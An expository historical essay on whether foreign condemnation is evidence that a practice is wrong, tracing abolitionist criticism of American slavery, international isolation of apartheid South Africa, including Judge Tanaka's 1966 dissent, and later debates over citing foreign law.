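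The campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, including emancipation, cost Britain an estimated 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. An estimated 5,000 Britons died in it, mostly of disease. Naval patrols and diplomacy account for only 0.05 percentage points of the annual cost. The larger items are business that Britain gave up, such as the slave trade itself (0.55) and exports to its own sugar colonies (0.54). These larger figures depend on a guess about how trade would have grown without abolition, so they are less certain than a naval budget would be. The estimate's eight items, as printed, add up to 1.95 percent, slightly more than its stated total of 1.78. Even a much lower total would be hard to reconcile with the idea that Britain profited.

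People who accept a loss to act on a belief probably hold it sincerely, but it may still be false. Some British arguments for abolition would have persuaded only people who shared the campaigners' theology, but others did not depend on it. In 1789, for example, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade because it was inhumane, although they expected to lose exports to Africa.

British campaigners saw the wrong, but at first they were criticizing their own country. Clarkson and Wesley condemned a trade that British ships dominated, so in 1788 they were domestic dissenters, and Benezet was the outsider among them. British campaigners became contemporary outsiders only when they turned to slavery in the United States, as many did after 1833.

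### The mails in 1835

American abolitionists tried to reach the South first. In 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society mailed pamphlets and newspapers to prominent southern citizens. A mob took these papers from the Charleston post office and burned them the following night before a crowd of about 2,000, roughly a seventh of the city's white population, as the historian Richard John recounts in a broadcast archived by Bunk.

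A mob could remove abolitionist papers from one post office, but stopping their delivery altogether required officials. The Charleston postmaster, Alfred Huger, set aside the papers that arrived later and asked Washington what to do. Amos Kendall, the postmaster general, declined to rebuke him. According to the Zinn Education Project, Kendall replied that officials had a higher obligation to their communities than to the law, and that it was patriotic to disregard laws when they were being used to destroy a community. BuzzFeed News' *The Post Office Has Always Been Political* reports that the postmaster of New York also refused to forward the papers, so they could no longer leave the port from which they had been shipped.

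In his report to Congress, reprinted by Gillman, Graber and Whittington in *The Post-Office Controversy*, Kendall denied that northerners were southerners' fellow citizens where slavery was concerned. He argued that on that subject the states were as independent of each other as before the Constitution, and that people in one state had no more right to interfere in another than in a foreign country. President Andrew Jackson asked Congress to ban "incendiary publications" from the southern mails. A Senate committee under John C. Calhoun of South Carolina rejected the idea because a Congress with the power to decide which papers were incendiary could also decide that some were not, and force the South to deliver them. Calhoun preferred to make postmasters obey whatever ban each state had passed.

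Hiland Hall, a congressman from Vermont, objected that one state could then keep out Catholic doctrine and another Protestant doctrine. Congress adopted neither plan. Its Post Office Act of 1836 forbade postmasters to withhold mail "unlawfully" but did not define the word. Many later postmasters general took the Act to mean that state bans still applied. From 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives also refused to debate antislavery petitions. Wiecek, in *Civil Liberties and the Antislavery Controversy*, treats the dispute over these petitions as the companion to the fight over the mails. James Henry Hammond, then a young congressman from South Carolina, was one of the first to demand that the House turn such petitions away.

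These measures made it dangerous to own an abolitionist text and nearly impossible to distribute them in large numbers. A wealthy planter could still read abolitionist books in private, but his poorer white neighbours would seldom have seen one, and South Carolina had made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read.

### Criticism from London

In June 1840 the British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society held the first World Anti-Slavery Convention in London, and Clarkson, aged 80, opened it. Several American societies had sent women as delegates, among them the Quaker minister Lucretia Mott. The convention voted overwhelmingly to exclude them, and they listened from behind a barrier. Elizabeth Cady Stanton, who sat with them, later traced the American women's rights convention of 1848 to that week. The men had come to London to correct other nations' injustices, but few of them saw that excluding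 the women was also unjust. American opinion could only partly correct this blind spot, because American abolitionists had just split over women's role in the movement.

Frederick Douglass crossed the Atlantic in August 1845. He had escaped from slavery in Maryland seven years earlier. His autobiography, published that May, named his owner, which put Douglass at risk of recapture. He lectured in Ireland, Scotland and England until the spring of 1847. In Scotland he urged the Free Church to return donations it had accepted from American slaveholders, but it refused. He also visited Clarkson, according to Cultural Cartography's *Thomas Clarkson*. British friends bought his freedom for £150 and later helped pay for his newspaper, the *North Star*.

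In London in May 1846, Douglass said he was denouncing his country abroad so that the slaveholder would find no sympathy in Britain, Ireland, Canada or Mexico, or among Native Americans, until shame forced him to free the people he enslaved. He wanted foreign disapproval to make slaveholders' position unbearable, rather than to prompt them to examine their beliefs. This could work even on people who already knew that slavery was wrong. Douglass did not need British help to see that wrong, but Britain gave him large audiences that were safer than those at home. American newspapers then reported his words, often to attack him.

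### Hammond's letters to Clarkson

One British text, a circular letter by Clarkson, certainly reached the American South. An English clergyman posted it from Suffolk in November 1844 to Hammond, who was just finishing a term as governor of South Carolina. Clarkson had addressed it mainly to Christians in the northern states. Hammond replied from his plantation on 28 January 1845 with the first of two long public letters. He had written to British critics before, as the Online Books Page lists a letter on slavery that he sent to the Free Church of Glasgow in 1844.

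Hammond's letters, later circulated as *Slavery in the Light of Political Science*, show that he was familiar with abolitionists' books. He cited the American abolitionist William Jay, figures from the British abolitionist Thomas Fowell Buxton, and a remark from a parliamentary debate that he believed Clarkson had recorded. So he did not reject the criticism for lack of access to it.

Hammond also replied that no one so far away could fully understand the local causes that shaped a social system, and that foreigners had no right to interfere in another country's institutions. Distance can mislead a critic, but Hammond did not dispute the facts on which Clarkson based his case, which were that some people owned others for life and owned their children after them. Living close to slavery did not make Hammond a reliable witness. In his letters he played down sexual relations between masters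 and enslaved women, but in a later private letter to his son he acknowledged his own with two women he owned, a mother and her daughter.

Hammond also attacked what Britain had achieved. Citing Buxton, he wrote that the Atlantic slave trade had grown from 45,000 people a year in 1787 to 150,000, and that naval patrols had only made the voyages deadlier. By Kaufmann and Pape's figures, the trade averaged about 52,500 people a year between 1811 and 1850, so Buxton's number was nearly three times too high. Hammond was right, though, that the patrols had not stopped the trade by 1845. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), they captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people over the whole campaign, but had at best modest success until Brazil passed its own law against the trade in 1850. British warships had entered Brazilian harbours that June. The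 trade, which Hammond had said force could never abolish, ended when Cuba banned further imports in 1867.

The charge of hypocrisy took two forms. Hammond first compared slaves with land. Clarkson's estate, he wrote, came down from Saxon or Norman conquerors who had taken it by violence, and New England farmers lived on the land of slaughtered Native Americans. He argued that if long possession made those titles good, it also made good his title to his slaves. But the comparison leaves out the children born to enslaved women on his plantation every year. Each of them was newly deprived of freedom, not taken in an ancient conquest, whereas inheriting a field deprives nobody new of freedom. A reader who accepted the comparison might also have concluded that the land titles were unjust.

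He then turned to free labourers in England and quoted official reports on children who worked in coal mines. If everything he quoted was true, England was wronging those children, but that didn't entitle South Carolina to keep slaves, any more than a thief can make his own theft lawful by pointing to another thief. British working-class radicals made a similar comparison, accusing middle-class abolitionists of caring more about slaves in the Caribbean than about exploited workers at home. Many of these radicals saw the comparison as a reason to help both groups.

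A critic's hypocrisy can still be a reason to doubt what they say. If British people were indignant only about cruelty far away, their indignation might have come from rivalry or the comfort of distance, and an American would have had reason to discount it. This was true of some British critics, but not of Clarkson, who had spent two decades attacking the slave trade while his own country led it. British concern also extended to the country's own mines. Hammond's evidence came from inquiries that the British government had ordered and published, and in 1842 Parliament had banned women, girls and boys under ten from working underground, whereas South Carolina had answered its critics by burning their pamphlets.

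A better case against Britain concerned what it bought. British mills depended on cotton grown by American slaves. In 1846, a year after Hammond wrote, Parliament began to phase out the duties that had discriminated against foreign sugar, and demand for slaves rose in Brazil and Cuba. A consistent Britain would have bought less from slaveholders. Its failure to do so is evidence of how far British people would act on their belief that slavery was wrong, but has little bearing on whether they were right.

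Hammond wrote that he could not remember a single moral truth that everyone acknowledged. Yet he relied on widespread agreement when it suited him, telling Clarkson that the Bible permitted slavery as all mankind had understood it for three thousand years.

His answer spread further in the South than Clarkson's circular did. A printer in Columbia, South Carolina, issued the letters as a pamphlet in 1845, and editors reprinted them in large proslavery collections in 1852 and 1860. The *Broadway Journal* in New York gave the pamphlet one sentence, describing it as an attempt to show that slavery was inevitable.

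### British opinion during the Civil War

When eleven slave states left the Union in 1860–61 and war followed, most British people still condemned slavery, but they disagreed about which side to support. President Abraham Lincoln said at first that he was fighting to preserve the Union, not to free slaves, so British sympathisers with the South could treat the war as a struggle for national independence. The *Times* of London leaned toward the Confederacy. William Gladstone, then chancellor of the exchequer, was the son of a slave owner who had received more than £100,000 for his slaves under the 1833 Act. In October 1862 Gladstone declared that the Confederate leaders had made a nation.

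The northern blockade meanwhile cut off the cotton that Lancashire's mills needed, and hundreds of thousands of people lost work or wages. On 31 December 1862 a meeting of working people in Manchester sent Lincoln an address in support of emancipation, and he thanked them in a public letter. Later writers often treated that meeting as representative of all Lancashire, but Mary Ellison, in *Support for Secession* (1972), found a good deal of sympathy for the South in the cotton towns. After Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation took effect on 1 January 1863, public meetings in favour of the Union multiplied, though Confederate sympathisers kept organising. British people generally believed that slavery was wrong, but that belief did not settle their views on the war, especially when the war put them out of work.

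### What American readers did with the criticism

British abolition influenced American readers who already opposed slavery. Free Black communities in the northern states celebrated 1 August, the anniversary of emancipation in the Caribbean, and campaigners used the British colonies as evidence that slavery could end without a massacre. A few white southerners also came to oppose slavery. Sarah and Angelina Grimké, daughters of a slaveholding judge in Charleston, moved to Philadelphia, joined the Quakers and became abolitionist speakers. In 1836 Angelina wrote an appeal to the Christian women of the South, and officials in Charleston burned the copies that arrived by post.

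Most southern leaders moved the other way. In the 1840s and 1850s they commonly defended slavery as a positive good, where earlier writers had often called it a necessary evil. Foreign criticism may have contributed, since people under attack often harden their position. But rising cotton profits and fear of revolts like Nat Turner's in Virginia in 1831 also encouraged this defense, and the causes are hard to separate. Kaufmann and Pape doubt that any help from abroad could have ended American slavery peacefully. A constitutional amendment needed approval from three-quarters of the states, and nearly half of them held slaves.

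The Confederate government once offered to end slavery in return for recognition by Britain and France. Early in 1865, close to defeat, it sent Duncan Kenner, a Louisiana congressman who owned hundreds of people, to Europe with the proposal. The British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, gave the Confederate envoy no encouragement. Kenner's mission shows that Confederate leaders understood British opinion well enough to know what might win its support. They made the offer because they needed allies, and there is no sign that Clarkson's arguments had persuaded them. South Carolina's legislature ratified the Thirteenth Amendment that November, after President Andrew Johnson had made ratification a condition of the state's return to the Union.

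## 1948 to 1994: South Africa's isolation over apartheid

President Johnson could set terms for South Carolina because the Union army had already defeated it, but no foreign army ever occupied South Africa over apartheid. Over four decades, foreigners who objected instead argued with white South Africans and refused to trade with them or play rugby against them.

Apartheid, Afrikaans for "apartness", was the system of racial law that the National Party built after a mostly white electorate voted it into office in May 1948. A 1950 law assigned every person to a racial group, which determined where people could live, whom they could marry and which schools their children attended. Black people, roughly 70 percent of the population, could not vote for Parliament and needed a pass to stay in a "white" city. The government set aside about 13 percent of the land as "homelands" for them, and from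 1970 it made them citizens of those homelands whether or not they had ever lived there. The system ended with the first election open to all adults, in April 1994.

In 1959 Albert Luthuli, president of the main Black opposition movement, the African National Congress, asked people abroad to boycott South African goods. Many outsiders who condemned apartheid at the time were therefore answering an appeal from inside the country, and much of what they knew came from South African exiles.

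### How condemnation grew

In 1946, before apartheid became official policy, India complained to the United Nations about South Africa's treatment of its Indian minority and stopped trading with South Africa. Two years later the General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. South Africa abstained because of the provisions on racial discrimination, according to EBSCO. Saudi Arabia and six communist states also abstained, according to the Malay Mail (2023), so South Africa was not yet alone.

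| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1948 | General Assembly adopts the Universal Declaration | 48 | 0 | 8 |
| April 1960 | Security Council calls on South Africa to abandon apartheid | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| November 1962 | General Assembly, in resolution 1761, asks members to cut diplomatic and trade links | 67 | 16 | 23 |
| November 1973 | General Assembly adopts the Apartheid Convention, which makes apartheid an international crime | 91 | 4 | 26 |
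| November 1977 | Security Council imposes a mandatory arms embargo | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The 1960 vote followed the killings at Sharpeville on 21 March, when police fired on a crowd protesting against the pass laws and killed 69 people by the official count. By 1962 the UN had 110 members, up from 58 in 1948, and many of the new members had recently been colonies. Their governments often voted together, so their votes were not fully independent. But many of their leaders, like the Haitians of 1791, knew racial rule from living under it.

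Sports bodies acted earlier than most governments. The International Olympic Committee kept South Africa out of the 1964 Games and expelled it in 1970. In 1968 the English cricket authorities picked Basil D'Oliveira for a tour of South Africa. He was from Cape Town, and South African law classed him as Coloured, meaning of mixed ancestry. The prime minister, John Vorster, refused to admit the team, and the English authorities cancelled the tour.

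The United States Congress passed its main sanctions law, the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, in 1986. The act banned new investment in South Africa and imports of South African coal, steel, uranium and farm goods. President Ronald Reagan vetoed it in September, and both chambers overrode him, the House by 313 votes to 83 and the Senate by 78 to 21.

### Why the richest states held back

Britain and France abstained in the Security Council in 1960. In 1962, both voted against resolution 1761, as did the United States and Japan. Only Britain, Portugal, South Africa and the United States voted against the Apartheid Convention. In October 1977, days before the arms embargo, Britain, France and the United States vetoed economic sanctions in the Security Council.

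Britain, France and the United States had a good deal to lose by isolating South Africa. Britain was the largest foreign investor there and could use a naval base near Cape Town until 1975. France sold the government fighter aircraft and submarines after Britain and the United States had cut back their own arms sales. American officials valued South Africa's minerals and its hostility to communism. In public, these governments argued that sanctions would hurt Black workers first. American diplomats also complained that the Apartheid Convention defined the new crime of apartheid too loosely.

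None of these governments defended apartheid as just, so their votes are poor evidence in its favour. They disagreed with the majority about what to do and how much to give up to do it. In *Norms in International Relations* (1995), the political scientist Audie Klotz asks why several of them eventually imposed sanctions anyway. The strategic and commercial reasons for tolerating South Africa remained in 1986. She argues that American campaigners had connected apartheid to the civil rights movement at home, which made support for the South African government look like a position on race in America. In her account, the norm of racial equality changed how politicians understood their country's interests. The township uprising that began in 1984 also made South Africa a riskier place to invest, so the norm was probably not the only cause.

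### The Reformed churches

Most Afrikaners, the white South Africans of mainly Dutch descent who dominated the National Party, belonged to Reformed churches, which are Protestant churches in the tradition of John Calvin. The largest, the Dutch Reformed Church, had separate "daughter" churches for Black and Coloured members. In 1857 its Cape synod had held that converts should preferably join existing congregations, and allowed separate services only as a concession to "the weakness of some". But by the 1940s its theologians were arguing from scripture that God had willed the separation of peoples. They cited the tower of Babel and a verse in Acts in which God makes all nations of one blood and sets the bounds of their habitation.

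Apartheid's defenders could answer a foreign liberal's objections by saying that he had different values, but they could not say this to Dutch or Scottish Calvinists, who accepted the same Bible and much the same confessions of faith. Their dispute with these Calvinists was about whether the texts supported apartheid. Defenders cited a verse in Acts, and critics replied that it begins with the unity of mankind and does not give governments authority to decide who belongs to which people.

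In December 1960, after the Sharpeville massacre, the World Council of Churches, an international fellowship of mainly Protestant and Orthodox churches, met its eight South African members at Cottesloe in Johannesburg. The delegates published only statements that at least 80 percent of them supported. In *The Cottesloe Declaration* (Cottesloe Consultation, 1960), they found no scriptural ground for banning mixed marriages and rejected the exclusion of any Christian from any church because of colour. They also held that people had a right to own land wherever they lived and to take part in governing the country. Meiring (2013), in *Remembering Cottesloe*, retells the meeting through the delegates' accounts and considers it a watershed for the Dutch Reformed Church.

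Most of the Dutch Reformed delegates voted for these statements, so argument with fellow believers had persuaded some influential insiders, at least briefly. The delegates of a smaller white church, the Nederduitsch Hervormde Kerk, rejected them. The prime minister, Hendrik Verwoerd, then announced that the delegates had spoken only for themselves and that the synods had yet to decide. In 1961 the Dutch Reformed synods repudiated the declaration and left the World Council. An unsigned article that year, *Changing Opinions in South Africa*, described a vast difference over race between the Dutch Reformed churches and practically every other recognised church. One Dutch Reformed delegate, Beyers Naudé, stood by what he had signed and gave up his ministry. In 1977 the government placed him under a banning order, which restricted his movements and made it illegal to quote him.

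Some historians believe the Cottesloe declaration rejected apartheid and prepared the way for the church's later change of mind. Strauss (2020) disputes this, arguing that the declaration left room for Dutch Reformed delegates who still believed in separation. He has a point, because those delegates issued their own statement calling racial differentiation defensible on Christian grounds.

The World Alliance of Reformed Churches went further in Ottawa in August 1982. It declared a *status confessionis*, meaning that the faith itself was at stake and churches could not stay neutral. It called the theological defence of apartheid a heresy and suspended both white churches. To return, they would have to open their services and communion to Black Christians, help the people who suffered under apartheid and reject the system without qualification. Foreigners passed this judgment, but the case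 for it came largely from South Africans whom the white church had taught and then excluded from its services. Allan Boesak, who led the argument, was a minister in the Dutch Reformed Church's daughter church for Coloured people. Before the vote, he and other South African delegates had declined to take communion with the white churches' representatives, because those churches would not share it with them at home.

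In 1986 the Dutch Reformed synod opened membership to all races and withdrew its claim that the Bible prescribed separation, and in 1990 it condemned apartheid more plainly. Thousands of members had left by then to form an all-white church. The Dutch Reformed Church regained full membership of the Alliance in 1998 and of the World Council in 2015, according to *Wat het die Wêreldgemeenskap van Gereformeerde Kerke in 1998 en die Wêreldraad*, an Afrikaans article on its return. The change fits the view that shared premises make outside criticism harder to dismiss. But it came 26 years after Cottesloe, when white South Africans were also facing sanctions and an uprising.

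### South Africa's defence

The South African government first replied that apartheid was an internal matter, citing Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, which bars the organisation from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. Britain accepted this argument until April 1961, when its delegate said apartheid was so exceptional that his government would treat it as a unique case. The argument concerns who may act and has no bearing on whether apartheid was right.

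South Africa governed South West Africa, now Namibia, under a League of Nations mandate that obliged it to promote the inhabitants' well-being. In November 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, took South Africa to the International Court of Justice, claiming that apartheid there broke the mandate. The court's *South West Africa Cases* (1965) contains South Africa's closing arguments, the most careful defence of apartheid that its government made to outsiders.

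That defence included a charge of double standards. Ernest Gross, the American lawyer for Ethiopia and Liberia, argued that international law forbade governments to allot rights by race or group. South Africa called Stefan Possony, an Austrian-born American political scientist, who listed many countries whose laws treated groups differently, including some whose constitutions promised equality. Liberia itself reserved citizenship for people of African descent. South Africa also proposed that the judges inspect South West Africa and visit South Africa and Ethiopia, but the International Court of Justice declined.

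Foreign wrongs could not justify South Africa's, just as Hammond's charge against England could not justify slavery. But those wrongs were relevant to Gross's legal claim, because a rule that few states follow is hard to call their custom.

Gross asked Possony who decides which group a person belongs to. "History defines it for you," Possony answered, adding that a government generally knows the reality in its own area. He offered criteria from a 1913 work by Stalin. Gross then asked whether it mattered who had a voice in choosing that government, and Possony agreed that, as a general statement, it did. In South West Africa only white people voted, so the people whom the classification restricted had no part in making it.

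South Africa's lawyers also attacked the evidence behind the UN's resolutions. They argued that delegates had relied on a small number of exiles whose claims were false. In 1965 several of these petitioners told a UN committee that South West Africa contained a nuclear reactor or a German rocket station. Tanzania's delegate then told a disarmament meeting that South Africa had an atomic testing centre at Tsumeb. The lawyers identified the installation as a German scientific institute. They also quoted a petitioner whose figures a UN committee had reprinted. He said white farms covered 75 percent of the land, or 93 million acres, and reserves covered 10 percent, or about 25 million acres. These figures are inconsistent, because those for white farms imply a territory half the size of the one implied by those for reserves.

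This was a serious point, because delegates who relied on the same few witnesses had not reached their views independently. But South Africa had helped to create the problem. In a written reply published by the International Court of Justice, Ethiopia and Liberia noted that South Africa had refused to let a UN committee enter the territory, so the committee had to question exiles elsewhere. Gross also avoided the problem by accepting every fact in South Africa's pleadings and arguing that the laws as South Africa itself described them, including the rule that Black miners could not become managers, were enough to condemn it.

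On 18 July 1966 the judges of the International Court of Justice divided seven to seven on the claim by Ethiopia and Liberia, and the president, Sir Percy Spender of Australia, used his casting vote to reject it. The majority held that the two countries had no legal right of their own at stake, so it did not rule on apartheid. A partisan periodical of that year, in the archive of South African History Online, complained that the West European judges had voted as a bloc. Those judges did vote together, but the judges from the United States and Japan voted with those from Mexico, Senegal and the Soviet Union.

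The General Assembly ended the mandate that October. In 1971 a differently composed Court advised, by 13 votes to 2, that South Africa's presence in the territory was illegal. South Africa had objected to three of the judges because they had earlier dealt with the territory as their governments' representatives at the UN, but the Court kept all three (International Court of Justice, 1971). Their votes as judges were therefore not wholly separate from the earlier UN votes. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, the British judge, dissented. His opening sentence, which *South West Africa And The International Court* (de Villiers, Wiechers and colleagues) quotes with approval, said that he respected the majority's humanitarian concern for the inhabitants but could not, as a jurist, accept its reasoning.

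### Tanaka on what agreement proves

Kotaro Tanaka, a former chief justice of Japan, was one of the seven judges who would have ruled on apartheid in 1966. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Tanaka* (1966) gives two separate arguments based on the agreement of nations and a third that does not depend on it.

Tanaka first argued that a body like the UN speeds up the formation of international custom. Custom traditionally formed over centuries, as states repeated the same practice and came to regard it as law. In the UN, each state can announce its position to all the others and hear their replies immediately. A single resolution binds nobody, he argued, but a long series of them on one subject is evidence of a general practice. The practice need not be unanimous, since otherwise any state could veto a rule by breaking it.

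He then turned to the general principles of law recognised by "civilized nations", which the Court's statute also lists as a source of law. He cited a survey that found equality clauses in about 73 percent of national constitutions. But he denied that those clauses create the right to equality, arguing that human rights existed before states and that a state can only confirm them. Using Roman terms, he placed rules of contract under the law of nations, which peoples develop for convenience, and human rights under natural law. Justinian's lawyers had used the same distinction when they wrote that slavery was lawful among all peoples but contrary to nature.

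If Tanaka was right, a large majority is good evidence of a right but cannot make or abolish one. His colleague Jacobus van Wyk, whom South Africa had appointed for the case, replied that the League had known of nearly all these policies and expressly approved many of them, according to extracts from the opinions published by AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states. Other powers had applied similar policies in their own mandates. But Wellington Koo, the Chinese judge, wrote that the League's Mandates Commission had consistently criticised the discrimination. To the extent that van Wyk was right, outside opinion in the 1920s shared South Africa's blind spot, and someone who trusted the majority then would have reached the opposite conclusion from someone who trusted it in 1966. Tanaka's answer was that the later custom revealed "what ought to have been clear 40 years ago". That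 assumes the later majority was the better judge, which needs evidence other than its size.

In his third argument, he wrote that equality means treating like cases alike and different cases according to their difference. Anyone who wants to treat people differently must show a reason that fits the difference. He accepted that children who speak different languages might reasonably attend different schools, and that treaties may protect a minority that wants protection. But he held that skin colour alone could not justify any difference in legal treatment.

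Tanaka then tested the government's reasons one at a time. It had defended the limit on Black promotion by saying that white workers would not serve under Black supervisors. He replied that this officially approved a prejudice the state had a duty to reduce. The government had also said that the limits were mutual, because white people faced restrictions in Black areas. He answered that one unjust restriction does not cancel another, and that far more Black people lived in the white areas than white people in the Black ones. These arguments don't depend on how many countries agreed with him, and anyone could have made them in 1920, when the League was approving the policies.

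### What white South Africans could read

South African officials controlled books more systematically than Charleston's postmasters had. From 1950 the government could ban communist publications, and it interpreted "communist" broadly. A censorship board began work in 1963 and banned thousands of titles, many of them imported. Quoting Nelson Mandela was illegal while he was in prison. The government also kept television out of the country until 1976, partly because one minister feared what foreign programmes would show about race.

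Peter McDonald, in *The Literature Police* (2009), found that many of the censors were literature professors, who sometimes passed a critical novel because only intellectuals would read it. White newspaper readers knew that the world condemned apartheid, because their leaders constantly complained about the criticism. But they seldom encountered the reasoning of Black opponents in their own words. A corpus collected from South African libraries in 1980 would have contained many official replies to critics but few of the criticisms.

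### Whether isolation changed anything

Philip Levy, an American economist, argued in *Sanctions on South Africa* (1999) that trade sanctions probably did little to end apartheid, because they came late and exporters could redirect many of their goods to other buyers. He gave more weight to Black resistance inside the country, the economic cost of wasting most people's abilities, and the collapse of Soviet communism, which weakened the fear that majority rule would bring a communist government. He acknowledged that sanctions may have had a psychological effect, which is hard to measure. The order of events partly supports him, since South Africa lifted its ban on mixed marriages in 1985 and abolished the pass laws in July 1986, before the US Congress passed its sanctions.

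Private lenders had already acted, however. In the summer of 1985 Chase Manhattan, a New York bank, stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers. Other banks followed, and the South African government suspended repayments on much of its foreign debt. Chase's chairman later said that the bank was protecting its money and had not intended to change South African policy.

Some people argued at the time that isolation made white voters more stubborn. In November 1977, weeks after the arms embargo, Vorster campaigned against foreign meddling and won 134 of the 165 seats in Parliament, the National Party's largest victory. In May 1987, seven months after the American sanctions law, the Conservative Party, which thought the government was conceding too much, became the official opposition. Unrest in the townships also frightened white voters in both periods, so these results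 don't prove that foreign pressure made them more stubborn, but they make it hard to claim that it quickly made them more willing to compromise.

Surveys suggest that whether white voters would accept change depended on what they had to give up. Theodor Hanf and his colleagues surveyed white South Africans in 1974 and 1977 for *South Africa: The Prospects of Peaceful Change* and found them much more willing to relax segregation in daily life than to share political power. No survey could show what they would have thought without the boycotts.

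In March 1992 President F. W. de Klerk asked white voters whether he should continue negotiating a new constitution, and almost 69 percent voted yes. His party had warned that a no vote would bring back sanctions and end the country's return to world sport. De Klerk did not ask whether apartheid had been wrong, so someone could vote yes to keep South Africa in international cricket and still believe that apartheid had been right.

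### Pressure and evidence

Suppose a white voter values his privileges under apartheid at 10 units and loses 4 to the taxes and military service that the system requires. If sanctions take another 8, he has a reason to vote against apartheid, since his total losses of 12 exceed the 10 he gains. But the sanctions give him no reason to think apartheid unjust, and if they are lifted, he will want his privileges back. An argument like Tanaka's imposes no losses on him but may convince him that he was never entitled to those privileges.

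A foreign act is evidence that a practice is wrong only if it would have been less likely had the practice been right. Chase's decision to call in its loans put great pressure on South Africa, but it was almost no evidence that apartheid was unjust, because Chase would have done the same to any country where it feared a default. India gave up an export market in 1946 with no prospect of profit, which is some evidence of sincere conviction, though India was also defending people of Indian descent. The Reformed Alliance's decision in Ottawa provided both pressure and evidence, because it suspended the white churches and gave them its reasons.

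A language model's training corpus can contain the evidence against apartheid, but it can't subject the model to the pressure of isolation. A model trained on South African newspapers from 1986 would learn to predict reports about sanctions, but it would not lose a job or a cricket tour because of them. It would have no pride for foreign criticism to hurt, though it would learn to imitate editorials by people who did. Repetition could still mislead it. The General Assembly restated its condemnation nearly every year, and each restatement would push the model's predictions a little further in the same direction, even if it added no new argument, while Tanaka's dissent, which fills more than seventy pages of law reports, might appear in the corpus only once.

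## 2002 to 2013: when agreement among societies counts as evidence

Judge Tanaka treated the agreement of most nations as good evidence of a right, but he did not say how strong that evidence was or what could undermine it. Between 2002 and 2013, several philosophers and American law professors worked on this problem, some of them using a 1785 theorem about juries.

### Open and closed impartiality

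In a 2002 article, Amartya Sen distinguished closed from open impartiality. A judge with closed impartiality sets aside her own interests and friendships and treats every member of her group fairly, but consults nobody outside it. A judge with open impartiality also considers the judgments of disinterested outsiders. As Richardson explains, closed impartiality can remove one member's bias toward himself but leaves any prejudice that all the members share, because the judge uses the group's common beliefs as her standard of fairness.

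Sen was mainly criticising theories that derive justice from an agreement among the citizens of one state, especially that of the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Such a person cannot favour herself, but she is still choosing with her fellow citizens, and Sen doubted that the procedure would free them from beliefs they all held. He preferred Smith's spectator, who can come from anywhere. He suggested that distant people might have something useful to say about the stoning of adulterous women in Afghanistan under the Taliban and about the death penalty in the United States.

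Golemboski (2018), in *The impartiality of Smith's spectator*, argues that Smith cannot help Sen in this way. A spectator that learned its standards at home has only closed impartiality, so it passes on the norms Sen wanted it to question. Golemboski proposes a minor amendment to Smith's account, in which a conscience includes more than one moral outlook. Richardson thinks Smith's theory already allows this, because the people who shape a conscience can include foreigners. The Grimké sisters fit Richardson's account fairly well, although Sarah had disliked slavery before she left Charleston.

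Contact of this kind helps only if the foreigners don't make the same mistake. Fraser also thinks Sen's openness may leave entrenched beliefs side by side in "fragile co-existence", without enough common ground for one to challenge another. Sen gives a reason to listen to outsiders but no rule for deciding how much their agreement should count, a question American judges were arguing about in a murder case.

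### *Roper v. Simmons*

In 1993 Christopher Simmons, aged 17, broke into a house in Missouri with a younger friend, tied up the woman who lived there and threw her from a bridge. A court sentenced him to death. On 1 March 2005, in *Roper v. Simmons*, the United States Supreme Court held by five votes to four that executing people for crimes committed before the age of 18 violates the Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments".

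Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion relied mainly on American evidence. He cited the thirty states that already ruled out such executions and the finding that adolescents are worse than adults at controlling their impulses. He then noted that only seven other countries had executed anyone since 1990 for a crime committed as a minor, among them Iran, China and Pakistan, and that all seven had since abolished or publicly disowned the practice. Kennedy wrote that world opinion confirmed the result but did not control it.

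Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, accused the majority of citing foreign law only when it supported their view, which he called "sophistry". By his count, only six countries allowed abortion on demand until a fetus could survive outside the womb, yet the Court had never treated that as a reason to change American abortion law. He also doubted that every government with a written rule against executing minors obeyed it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor also dissented but agreed with the majority that foreign law was relevant.

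Selective citation can make worthless evidence look strong. Suppose a court decides ten cases on which most other countries share a view, and its decision matches that view in five. If the court cites foreign law only in those five, its readers will see most other countries agreeing with it every time it cites foreign law. They would see the same if the court had decided all ten cases by coin toss. A court could answer Scalia's charge by choosing which countries to count, and on which kinds of questions, before looking up their views.

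The practice had critics before *Roper*. *Citing Foreign Courts*, a December 2004 post on the blog Leiter Reports, accepts that a foreign opinion may contain an argument worth borrowing, but objects to treating the decision itself as a reason to follow it or as evidence of an emerging international consensus. By that standard, an American judge could use Tanaka's argument that skin colour is no ground for different treatment, but not his survey of the world's constitutions. Congress held hearings on the practice and considered bills against it, and Scalia debated it publicly with his colleague Stephen Breyer, as Rosenkranz recounts in *Condorcet and the Constitution* (2007).

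### Three conditions

Posner and Sunstein (2006), in *The Law of Other States*, argue that if many states have considered a question separately and most have reached the same answer, their agreement is a reason to think the answer correct. Courts already behave as if they believed this. Posner and Sunstein cite a study in which the courts of twelve American states referred to courts in other states in 34.8 percent of their decisions. They also report that South Africa's highest courts made at least 1,258 references to foreign courts between 1994 and 1998, the first years after apartheid. In 1995 the country's new Constitutional Court surveyed the law of many nations before it abolished the death penalty.

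The inference holds only under certain conditions:

1. **Sincere judgment.** The practice reflects what the people or officials of the other state believe, on information of their own.
2. **Similarity.** The other state is enough like one's own for its answer to carry over.
3. **Independence.** The other state reached its answer without mimicking anyone.

Spain's 1817 treaty against the slave trade does not meet the condition of sincere judgment, because Britain paid Spain £400,000 to sign it. Wesley's tract is not independent, since he took half of it from Benezet. Posner and Sunstein illustrate similarity with a Texas court deciding whether to give workers more protection from dismissal. Other states have done so without visible harm to their economies, which is useful to know if the Texan economy resembles theirs. Hammond was in effect denying similarity when he told Clarkson that no one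 so far away could understand South Carolina.

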